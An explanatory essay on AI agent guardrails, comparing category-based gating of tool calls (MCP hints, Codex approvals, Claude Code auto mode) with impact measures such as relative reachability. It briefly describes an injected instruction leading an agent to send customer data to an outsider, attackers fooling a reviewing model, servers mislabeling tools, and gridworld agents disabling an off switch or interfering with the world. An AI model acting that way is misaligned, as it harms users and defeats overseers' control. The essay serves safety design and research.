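# Can the Impact of an Action Be Judged from a Coarse Category of Effect?

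## What it means to judge an action by its category

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines agents similarly and treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behavior. A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool and consists of the tool's name and its arguments. In a sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains an open standard for connecting agents to tools, the name is "search" and the argument is the query "otters".

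An agent with the right tools can delete a production database or email the wrong customer, so organizations use guardrails. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes guardrails as controls that monitor and constrain an agent before, during or after it acts. The gate is the part that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, block it or ask a person.

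Many gates decide by category of effect, a broad label for what a call does, such as read, write or destructive. In the basic permission table that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, its coding agent, file reads and text searches need no approval, while shell commands and file edits do. Such labels are easy to assign because they are syntactic. They depend on the form of the call (the tool's name, the text of the command, or a label the tool's developer declared), so nobody has to work out what the call will do.

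A category is therefore a function of the call alone. Impact, meaning how much an action changes the world in ways that matter, is a function of three things:

- category = f(call)
- impact = g(call, state of the world, what follows)

If the same call is made in two different situations, f has to return the same answer both times, but g does not. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, describes a user who wants a summary of internal customer feedback for the product team. The agent collects notes, extracts customer identifiers, accepts an instruction planted by an attacker, and sends the summary to an outsider. The last step is an ordinary "send", made dangerous by what the agent had gathered and where the message went. *AgentBoundary* (2026), another evaluation of tool-using agents, accounts for this formally by modelling a tool call as a transition between states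 of the environment and applying the safety constraint to the transition that took place.

It is still unclear how much a gate loses by using only f, and whether it can recover enough of that loss without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Three dimensions of impact

Reversibility concerns whether someone can restore the earlier state after an action, who can do it, and how difficult it is. Someone who drops a letter into the recycling bin can easily take it back out until the truck arrives, but not afterward, so the reversibility of the same action can change over time.

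Scale is how many things or people an action affects, and how badly. Engineers call the reach of an action its blast radius. At night, a misdialed call wakes one household, while a false fire alarm wakes the whole building.

A downstream consequence is an effect that appears later, or only through other actions, systems or people. For example, someone who leaves the freezer door ajar at bedtime doesn't discover the thawed food until breakfast.

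These dimensions can vary independently. An action can be large but reversible, like overwriting a million database rows that have a good backup, or small but irreversible, like burning the only print of a photograph. They also overlap. IMDA lists the difference between reading and writing and reversibility as separate factors in an agent's risk, but also notes that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers downstream obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Its example of a cascade is a made-up inventory figure that leads later steps to order too little stock or far too much.

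Research on impact measures draws much the same distinctions, mostly with examples about vases. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object to a simple test of irreversibility because the test penalizes an agent equally for breaking one vase and for breaking a hundred. They also consider an agent that puts an intact vase on a conveyor belt, where the vase will break two steps later. Their measure, relative reachability, and a related one, attainable utility, compare what remains possible after an action with what would have remained possible without it.

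### Impact is not authorization

A high-impact action can be what the user wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that smashes a vase standing in its shortest path across a room with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but the omelette requires broken eggs, while the first agent could have walked around the vase. Breaking the vase is therefore a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require.

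An action is authorized if the user, or a rule that binds the user, permits it. Even a drastic action can be authorized, as when a customer asks a company to erase an account and everything in it. An agent that reads a colleague's private calendar may be acting without authorization, although it alters nothing. Accordingly, IMDA counts unauthorized actions and erroneous actions as different types of risk.

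Several recent designs record an action's risk separately from its authorization. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a proposal for limiting which tools an agent can see, gives every tool a risk level (low, medium or high) and, in another field, lists the authorizations required before a risky tool becomes visible. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade flagged coding sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from a similar distinction, that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

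A gate must account for both a call's impact and whether the user would have accepted it. Blocking every high-impact call would stop the customer's erasure request, and allowing every call to an authorized tool would let through mistaken uses of that tool. When counting a gate's errors, a harmful call is therefore one with a serious impact that the user would not have accepted. A false negative is a harmful call that the gate allows, and a false positive is a non-harmful call that it blocks.

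### A folder, with and without a snapshot

A small example shows what the label leaves out. A folder has n files, each either present or absent, and one call deletes k of them. A permanent snapshot of all n files, meaning one the agent cannot remove, may or may not exist outside the folder.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, covering which files are present and whether there is a snapshot. Three files can be present or absent in eight patterns, and each pattern can occur with or without a snapshot, so a folder of three files has sixteen states. An action is what the agent does in one step. The agent can delete files, or restore missing ones if the snapshot exists. Without a snapshot, an absent file stays absent. A rule called the transition function gives the next state for each state and action, or the odds of each possible next state where chance plays a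 part.

The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, so it represents what would happen without the agent, including whatever other people and programs do. If nothing else is changing a folder, the no-op leaves every file where it was. If a colleague's cleanup script is due to run during that step, the script still runs.

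A call may delete one file or all n files, and a snapshot may or may not exist. All four cases have the label "delete", so the category does not distinguish losing one file that the owner can restore in a minute from losing the only copy of everything.

A gate that reads the arguments as well as the tool's name does somewhat better. If the call lists three files, k is at most three. But if the call is to delete "everything older than January", k depends on what the folder holds. The snapshot is a harder case, because it is a fact about the storage system and appears nowhere in the call. The call also doesn't show whether a payroll program will try to read one of the files tonight.

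Cloud storage provides a closely related example. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that a simple delete request cannot permanently remove an object from Amazon's S3 storage service when the customer has turned versioning on. The service keeps the older version and adds a marker that makes the object look deleted. With versioning off, there is no older version to restore, yet Amazon's documentation refers programmers to the same code examples for both kinds of storage. When versioning is on, only a request that names a particular version removes it permanently, and the text of that request does show the danger.

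### One thousand delete calls

Suppose a gate receives 1,000 calls labeled "delete", and 8 of them are harmful. The gate's only input is the label, so it can't distinguish the harmful calls from the harmless ones. Blocking them all would stop 992 harmless calls, while allowing them all would let 8 harmful ones through.

The numbers are invented, but a rate of 8 in 1,000 is not unrealistic. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is only a rough comparison, because the figure covers all kinds of calls, not just deletes, counts irreversible actions rather than harmful ones, and relies on Claude's own classifications.

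Which policy is better depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless stop. If one missed harm is as bad as L needless stops, then allowing everything is as bad as 8L needless stops, and blocking everything causes 992. The two are equal at L = 124. L is presumably far higher for a gate in front of a production database, which should block, and may well be lower for one in front of a scratch folder, which should then allow. In general, if h of a category's N calls are harmful, allowing them all misses h harms and blocking them all causes N − h needless stops, so judging by the label avoids error only when h is zero or N.

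Counting only prevented harm doesn't show whether a system is still useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a study of how agents should verify facts before acting, points out that a system can reduce its harmful action rate to zero by declining every action, but it would then be useless.

Asking a person to approve every delete works poorly because people stop reading the prompts. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time. At the overall rate, a person who answered all 1,000 prompts would stop about one of the 8 harmful deletes. The testers may have been careless because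 they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Even so, answering a thousand prompts seems unlikely to make anyone more attentive.

### One more fact, and its price

Suppose the gate can also check whether a folder has a snapshot, which the label does not record, and that 940 of the deletes hit folders with a snapshot and 60 hit folders without one. Of the 8 harmful calls, 7 are among the 60. The eighth hit a folder with a snapshot but still caused harm, because a program needed the file before anyone could restore it. The gate blocks the 60 and allows the 940.

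| Policy | Harmless calls stopped | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Block every delete | 992 | 0 |
| Allow every delete | 0 | 8 |
| Block 60 deletes at random | 59.5 on average | 7.5 on average |
| Block the 60 without a snapshot | 53 | 1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both policies block 60 calls. Knowing about the snapshot reduces both kinds of error. The split allows 939 harmless calls and one harmful call that blocking everything would have stopped.

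The snapshot helps because harmful calls are far more common in one group (7 in 60) than in the other (1 in 940). Splitting the same calls by day of the week wouldn't help if every day had 8 harmful calls per 1,000, because each smaller category would have the same problem as the original.

Even an informative fact is useful only if it changes a decision. Blocking is the better policy when L exceeds 53/7 (about 7.6) in the group without snapshots, but only when L exceeds 939 in the group with snapshots. Between those values, the gate should block actions in the first group and allow them in the second. Below 7.6 it should allow both and above 939 it should block both, so in those ranges looking up whether snapshots exist would be wasted effort.

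The same arithmetic gives the value of knowing about the snapshot. At L = 124, where the label helps least, either blanket policy does as much harm as 992 needless stops. The split leads to 53 needless stops and one miss, which counts as 124, for a total of 177. That is 815 fewer over 1,000 calls, so looking up the snapshot is worthwhile as long as each lookup is less than about four-fifths as burdensome as a needless stop.

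Looking up the actual state of a system can take little time and computing power. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, Anthropic's automated gate receives the repository's current status, which shows what the command would discard. Interpreting a situation takes more time and computing power. To limit this, the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* first runs a fast check that gives a one-word answer, then uses slower written reasoning only for the calls that the first check flags.

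Someone outside the gate has to keep the snapshot, and AWS charges its normal storage rates for every version of an object. Customers can also set rules that permanently remove old versions, so turning versioning on does not guarantee that yesterday's file still exists. The folder example avoids this problem by assuming the snapshot is permanent, but a working gate has to keep checking that an action can still be undone. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that reconstructs the current state at every turn from the database and the agent's past calls, then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action. It also needs a person to write down in advance, tool by tool, what can reverse what.

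## The categories that agent guardrails use

Most gates use much less information than POLAR's, often just a few yes-or-no labels that the tool's developer filled in. The Model Context Protocol has had such labels since March 2025. In the protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client connects an agent to them. The server sends the client the labels with its list of tools, before the agent makes any call, so they describe a tool and not a particular use of it.

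### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol has four labels, called hints, that describe a tool's behavior. Its schema defines each one and gives the value a client should assume if the developer leaves it out. The last column lists uses that the project suggests to client developers.

| Hint | What "true" asserts | Default | What a client can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
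| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, and does not only add | true | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a tool with no hints counts as one that may destroy things, may reach outside systems and isn't safe to repeat. But these defaults add caution only if clients follow them, and the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in March 2026 that clients vary in how strictly they do.

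The four yes-or-no labels give ten meaningful combinations instead of sixteen, because the destructive and idempotent hints mean nothing for a read-only tool. Two of the ten are for read-only tools (open or closed world), and eight are for tools that write. The hints give a gate no information about a tool beyond which of these ten categories its developer chose.

Developers often don't choose a category, and many servers ship without hints. Even the protocol's own example server, which shows developers how to use the protocol's features, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. That month, maintainers merged a fix that olaservo had submitted in January (*feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, 2026).

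Honest developers can also disagree about which label is right. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an independent guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Vaughan gives a sample label that marks a tool for deleting a user as not idempotent. His stated reason is that deleting twice differs from deleting once. That looks wrong under the schema's definition, since the second call finds nothing left to delete. The guide also marks a tool that sends automated messages to other systems as idempotent, which is correct if the receiving system ignores duplicates but not if each message triggers a payment.

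In the schema, "destructive" is the opposite of "additive", which makes it narrower than the ordinary word. An email adds a message to someone's inbox without overwriting anything, so a developer could label an email tool non-destructive in good faith, even though nobody can reliably take an email back. (The section on reversibility discusses how often such labels disagree with whether an action can be undone.) None of the hints covers the scale of an action's effects.

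### Hints from untrusted servers

A server can declare that a tool is read-only and then delete the user's files. When developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint. Clients must distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

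In practice, most clients have very little information about a server. According to the Model Context Protocol project, they trust any server that someone has installed, so a stranger's server from the internet is trusted as much as one that a company wrote for its own staff.

The dispute matters more for "read-only" than for "destructive". A dishonest server can gain from calling a dangerous tool safe, but it gains very little from calling a safe tool dangerous. A client can therefore act on "destructive" from almost any server, though this will cause some needless prompts, but it should act on "read-only" only if it has a reason to believe the label. Codex follows this logic when labels conflict. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool call always needs approval if the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

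The project also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and can be useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract is enforced by other software, so a false label makes no difference. If a proposed label's value depends on the label being true, the project advises putting the guarantee elsewhere, such as in the authorization system or the environment where the tool runs.

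One example of a contract is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system itself refuses certain actions. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex uses a sandbox to limit what commands can do on the user's machine. If a command tries to write outside its permitted folders, it fails, regardless of what anyone said about it beforehand.

But a sandbox can limit only what runs inside it. Vaughan writes that even a malicious server with false labels cannot get past Codex's defenses if the sandbox and a second reviewing model are properly set up, which seems too strong a claim for remote servers. If a tool on someone else's computer deletes a repository there, no restriction on the user's laptop will stop it, and the reviewing model can only predict the effect from the call and its context. The enforceable limit then has to be in the credentials, for example an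 access token that lacks permission to delete repositories.

### Proposals for new hints

By the spring of 2026, contributors to the Model Context Protocol had filed about half a dozen proposals for more tool annotations. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April, set up an interest group to consider them together, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. The group's agenda listed four draft proposals. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification.

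The most relevant proposal on that agenda, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would let a client get labels for a specific call rather than for a whole tool. Suppose that one tool, manage_files, can both read and delete. A label for the whole tool has to describe the worst case, so a client that follows it will ask for confirmation even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the client could first send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments. If the argument were "read", the server would label the call read-only.

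This would give the gate a label for each call instead of each tool. The label could in principle also reflect information that the server often has and the gate lacks, such as whether a storage server keeps old versions of a file. The proposal doesn't require this, however, and its examples depend only on the arguments. The label would still be a hint, and a dishonest server could mislabel each call as easily as each tool.

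Another draft, SEP-1913, covers trust and sensitivity. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a code contribution for it by kapil8811, lists what servers could declare: how sensitive the data is (medical, financial, credentials and so on), where inputs come from and outputs go, and how severe the outcome is. Including severity would bring the labels closer to impact, but a developer would have to judge in advance how bad an outcome will be for users whose circumstances the developer has never seen.

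Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early version of a third proposal because he couldn't see what a client would do differently with the new labels. The project has since made that the first question it asks about any new annotation. The snapshot in the folder example had to pass the same test.

None of these proposals had succeeded by late November 2026. The Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained no new tool hints, and the schema still had the original four. The next release is due on March 30, 2027, and will probably not include new hints. The five priority areas in the project's November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) include agent identity and better transport, but not hints about tool behavior. (One item does concern "annotations", but those describe the intended audience and priority of a piece of content.) Proposals outside the priority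 areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard, and older ones need a new endorsement from a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review.

### Risk ratings and approval settings

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends that developers rate every tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on factors like whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake. The rating can trigger an automatic response, such as a pause for further checks.

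These ratings come closer to measuring impact than the protocol's hints do, because they include reversibility and financial impact, which the hints omit. They also avoid much of the trust problem, because the team that builds the agent assigns them and has no motive to deceive itself. But OpenAI gives no rule for combining the factors, so one team could rate a tool that makes small, irreversible purchases as low risk and another could rate it as high risk.

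Like the hints, the rating applies to the tool as a whole rather than to each call. One of the guide's sample agents has a tool for starting refunds, and one of its diagrams shows an attacker asking for a refund of $1,000. A refund of $5 would go through the same tool with the same rating. The rating can't distinguish the two refunds, though a team could add a separate rule about the amount.

OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. For shell commands and file edits, the main criterion is location. The agent needs approval to edit a file outside the permitted folders, to use a network connection that the sandbox blocks, or to run a command with extra privileges. A command that can run inside the sandbox is considered routine. This works well for protecting the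 rest of the machine, but by that criterion alone, a command that wipes out a day's unsaved changes inside the project folder is also routine.

Location doesn't help with tools from outside servers, so Codex relies on the hints. Vaughan gives the example of a server with one tool that searches issues, one that creates them, and one that deletes a whole repository. Codex's earlier settings forced users to trust or distrust such a server as a whole. The "writes" mode, added in July 2026, lets the reads run and asks the user about the writes. For any app they choose, users can also turn off all tools whose hints mark them as destructive, or all those marked as having contact with the outside world. These settings block the tools outright instead of prompting the user, but they still depend on the hints.

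Codex's approval prompts show how coarse a category can become in use. Vaughan reports that when a user chooses "Allow and remember", Codex stores the approval under the server, the connection and the name of the tool, but not the arguments. Someone who approves one harmless update to a customer record has therefore also approved later updates to any other record until the session ends.

| Scheme | Who assigns the category | What it applies to | Criteria |
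|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol hints | The tool's developer | A tool | Modifies anything; deletes or overwrites; safe to repeat; outside contact |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | The team building the agent | A tool | Read or write access; reversibility; account permissions; money at stake |
| Codex, for commands and file edits | OpenAI's defaults and the user's settings | A command or edit | Location of the change; network use; extra privileges |
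| Codex, for outside tools | The tool's developer, then the user's settings | A tool | The protocol's hints |

### An older precedent: safe methods on the web

The web has had similar categories for decades. Every request that a browser sends has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the standard also known as RFC 9110, define a method as "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe. A method is "idempotent" if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT, which replaces something, and DELETE. (This is another reason to doubt the sample label for deleting a user.)

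The standard separates safe methods from the rest so that software such as search engines' crawlers can follow links automatically without risking damage, a purpose close to that of a modern gate. However, "safe" describes what the client asks for. The standard explicitly allows for the possibility that a server does something else in response, in which case the client is not to blame.

In May 2005, people lost data because of that gap. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Following a link sends a GET request, which should have been harmless, but many web applications had put actions such as "delete" behind ordinary links. 37signals, a company that made online organizers, investigated after customers complained that their pages were disappearing, and warned other developers on its blog that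 the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page. Many sites had an "are you sure?" pop-up that appeared only when a person clicked, so the accelerator, which requested the address directly, never triggered it.

The web applications were at fault under the standard of the time, which already said that GET should only retrieve, but their customers were still harmed. A client that trusts a label is at risk whenever a server's label is wrong. Such errors can go unnoticed for years if only people use the links, because people read the word "delete" and don't click unless they mean to. Agents resemble the accelerator in that they make many calls that no person looks at, but they can usually read the word "delete" too.

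### Why the text cannot settle the effect

A gate could work out the category from the text of a command instead of relying on what developers declare. This is easy for simple commands but impossible in general. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: no procedure can correctly decide, from the text of every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

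Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program would ever delete a file. For any program P that only does calculations, someone could write a second program that runs P and then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

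Under the theorem, a checker can still be right about most programs and answer "unsure" about the others. Few of the commands that agents run resemble the strange programs in the proof. The more common obstacle is that the text of a command refers to code stored elsewhere. To determine what "run cleanup.py" does, a gate has to read cleanup.py, whose contents are part of the state of the world.

Database queries are a good example. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a query that retrieves data begins with the word SELECT, and it is natural to treat that word as a mark of safety. Copes, in *Agents and tools*, a programming course, advises developers to let an agent run SELECT before giving it permission to write. Compare these two queries:

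- `SELECT name FROM customers;`
- `SELECT refresh_summary();`

The first query retrieves names. The second calls refresh_summary, a function stored in the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, such a function can contain a command that deletes every order from last year. Both queries begin with SELECT, and the text of the second doesn't show whether the function deletes anything.

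Copes's advice is still sound if the database enforces it, which makes it a contract. In PostgreSQL, a client can open a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects ordinary inserts, updates and deletes, including those inside a function. Nobody has to predict what refresh_summary will do, because its deletion fails when the function runs. An account that has permission only to read tables is a weaker safeguard, because a function's owner can set it to run with the owner's permissions. A read-only account that calls such a function may therefore delete data.

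Elsewhere in the course, Copes is more skeptical about words. He points out that "deploy" leaves open how to verify or undo the deployment, and that publishing a preview of a website needs very different approval from replacing the live version.

### The case for categories

Almost every gate still uses categories somewhere, for good reasons. Looking up a label takes almost no time and no extra model call, so a gate can do it for every action, including the thousands that pose no risk. A gate can also use labels before an agent acts, by removing a whole class of tools from the agent's list.

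Category rules are also predictable. A rule that requires approval for every write does so every time, so users can learn what to expect. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get the agent to make a bad call, and might get a second model that reviews calls, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, to approve it. The hidden text has no effect on a rule based only on the tool's name, although the attacker can still look for a tool that the rule allows.

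Predictable rules are easier to audit. OpenAI says Codex can export logs of approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests, which OpenAI's own security team uses to investigate suspicious events. If a guardrail made its decision by category, an investigator can reapply the rule to the logged call and get the same answer. A model's written judgment may contain more detail, but running the model again might not reproduce it.

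Categories can also be conservative, which is the best reply to Rice's theorem. A gate can keep a short list of commands that certainly don't write and treat everything else as a possible write, so it doesn't need to recognize every harmless command. If the list is right, the gate may stop some commands needlessly, but it won't miss a write. The Unix command `find` searches for files, but its `-delete` option removes every file it finds, so a list that allows `find` by name alone is not conservative.

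Even a correct list is cautious only about commands that write. A command that displays a file of passwords would pass because it changes nothing, though what the agent does next with the passwords may be serious. Needless stops are also a problem, because they produce prompts that people stop reading.

Tool developers can make categories work better than any gate can on its own by building narrower tools, so that all the calls under one label should get the same answer from the gate. If manage_files is split into one tool that reads and another that deletes, the reads no longer carry a destructive label. Copes also recommends narrower tools for safety, such as giving an agent that sorts bug reports a tool that can read them but not close them. However, the Model Context Protocol project observes that models tend to get worse at choosing the right tool as the list gets longer, so splitting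 tools may lead the agent to make more wrong calls.

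## Relative reachability: impact as lost options

Splitting tools makes labels more accurate, but a label still depends only on the call. Relative reachability also depends on the state of the world, because it measures the options an action removes. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2018 and revised it in 2019.

The researchers work in reinforcement learning and were not designing a gate. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room will probably forget to mention the vases, the furniture and everything else the robot should leave alone. The researchers wanted a general penalty that would cover such omissions without the designer having to list them.

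### A penalty instead of a ban

The agent's total reward at each step has two parts:

- total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, and s′ is the baseline, the state s is compared with. The deviation measure d calculates how far s is from s′, and β (beta) sets how much that distance counts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that most impact measures fit this form, so researchers can study the baseline, the deviation measure and β separately.

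The vase and the omelette show why the researchers chose a penalty. Suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 50, each step subtracts 1, and walking around the vase takes two extra steps. The agent then goes around the vase if β × d is more than 2. If making the omelette also earns 50, the agent breaks the eggs as long as β × d is less than 50. If d is 0.5 in both cases, any β between 4 and 100 produces the right behavior in both.

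A ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would forbid the omelette no matter how much someone wanted it. The penalty separates the two cases without a definition of "necessary", because the agent loses little reward by avoiding the vase but all of it by not breaking the eggs. However, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of damage.

Nobody has a principled way to choose β. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she would start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to work. She added that a designer who lowers it in large steps might skip the useful range.

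### Three baselines and two bad incentives

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state that would have followed if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its latest action.

In a folder that nobody else touches, all three are the same for the agent's first call. They differ once the agent has acted several times or the world changes by itself.

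Krakovna and colleagues tested this with gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi environment, the agent's task is to reach a goal square while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for that loss and can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this behavior interference. With the same baseline, an agent that works in a shared folder would have a reason to stop a colleague's scheduled cleanup script. Both inaction baselines remove the incentive, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

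The vase environment has the same belt, but it carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world in which the vase is broken, so a rescued vase can count as a deviation. The agent may then rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents this because, after the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would count as a deviation.

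### Inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step, so on its own it misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. When it breaks, replacing the agent's latest action with a no-op would not have saved it.

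Inaction rollouts solve this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once starting from the current state and once from the baseline. The deviation measure then compares the two predictions step by step.

| Steps ahead | If the agent puts the vase on the belt | If it takes a no-op instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt |
| 1 | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt |
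| 2 | Broken | Intact, off the belt |

The difference in the last row adds to the penalty as soon as the agent puts the vase down. But the prediction requires a model of what the world does by itself. For a gate, that model would have to include which programs will run tonight and which files they will read.

### From unreachability to relative reachability

The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x, y), is a number from 0 to 1. In the undiscounted version, it is the probability that the agent ever gets from x to y if it follows the best policy for reaching y. In a deterministic environment, R is 1 when y is reachable and 0 when it isn't.

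The discounted version also accounts for time. If the shortest route takes N steps, then R(x, y) = γᴺ, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. Where chance affects the number of steps, R is the highest average of γᴺ that the agent can achieve.

The simplest deviation measure built from this is unreachability:

- unreachability = 1 − R(s, s′)

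It measures how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline. The direction matters because an ordinary distance between states is the same both ways, so it would penalize saving a vase from breaking as much as breaking one (Krakovna, 2018, *AI Safety*).

But unreachability measures only how hard it is to return to one particular state. After the agent breaks one vase, it can't return to the state in which all the vases were intact, so undiscounted unreachability is 1, the maximum. It is still 1 after the agent breaks a hundred vases. Similarly, an agent that has broken an egg for an omelette would receive no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna calls this a "what the hell effect": once a task has required one irreversible action, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

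Relative reachability considers every state instead of just the baseline:

- relative reachability = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

For each state x, the formula takes how reachable x is from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is from the current state. The "max" sets negative results to zero, so new options cannot cancel lost ones.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. If both start intact, all four states are reachable. Breaking one vase cuts off the two states in which it is intact, for a score of 2/4. Breaking both leaves only one reachable state, for a score of 3/4. The formula also distinguishes between the vases. Suppose the second vase would have broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks the first. Two states are reachable either way, so a simple count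 of options would show no change. Relative reachability is 1/4, because one of the four states, the one in which only the first vase is intact, was reachable from the baseline and no longer is.

In the box environment, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on a different side of the box from where it started. Since the agent can't return to the exact starting state on either path, the unreachability penalty is 1 for both, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner path, because that path makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

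### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They also tested attainable utility, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they compared penalizing only decreases, as in the formula above, with penalizing both decreases and increases.

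The table lists the environments where each agent behaved badly by taking the sushi, returning the vase to the belt, or pushing the box into the corner.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Box, vase | Box |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases | Sushi | None | None |
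| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted, either version | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decreases | Sushi | Vase (some of the time) | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all differences | Sushi | Vase | None |

Unreachability failed in the box environment with every choice of baseline. Its success with the sushi is also misleading. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so when that state is the baseline, the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. A summary of the results, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, says unreachability passes this test "arguably, for the wrong reason".

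Discounting explains most of the failures with the vase. When the vase is safe on the floor, the agent needs a few steps to reach any state in which it is broken. In the inaction baseline, the vase has already broken, so those states are immediately available. The rescue therefore makes them slightly less reachable. Without discounting, a few extra steps don't reduce reachability, so the agent has nothing to offset unless the measure also penalizes gains in reachability.

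The successes are weaker evidence than the failures. For each penalty and environment, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A failure means none of the eight values worked well, while a success shows only that a suitable value existed, and a designer who didn't already know the right behavior might not have found it.

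Only the box environment shows a benefit from having a penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0 there, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior, but scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. Those two test whether a penalty creates new problems.

In a fourth environment, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalize only decreases, but not under those that penalize all differences. This makes sense because staying on gives the agent more options than it would have in the baseline, and only the penalties on all differences count gains. But penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

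### Doubts about the stepwise baseline

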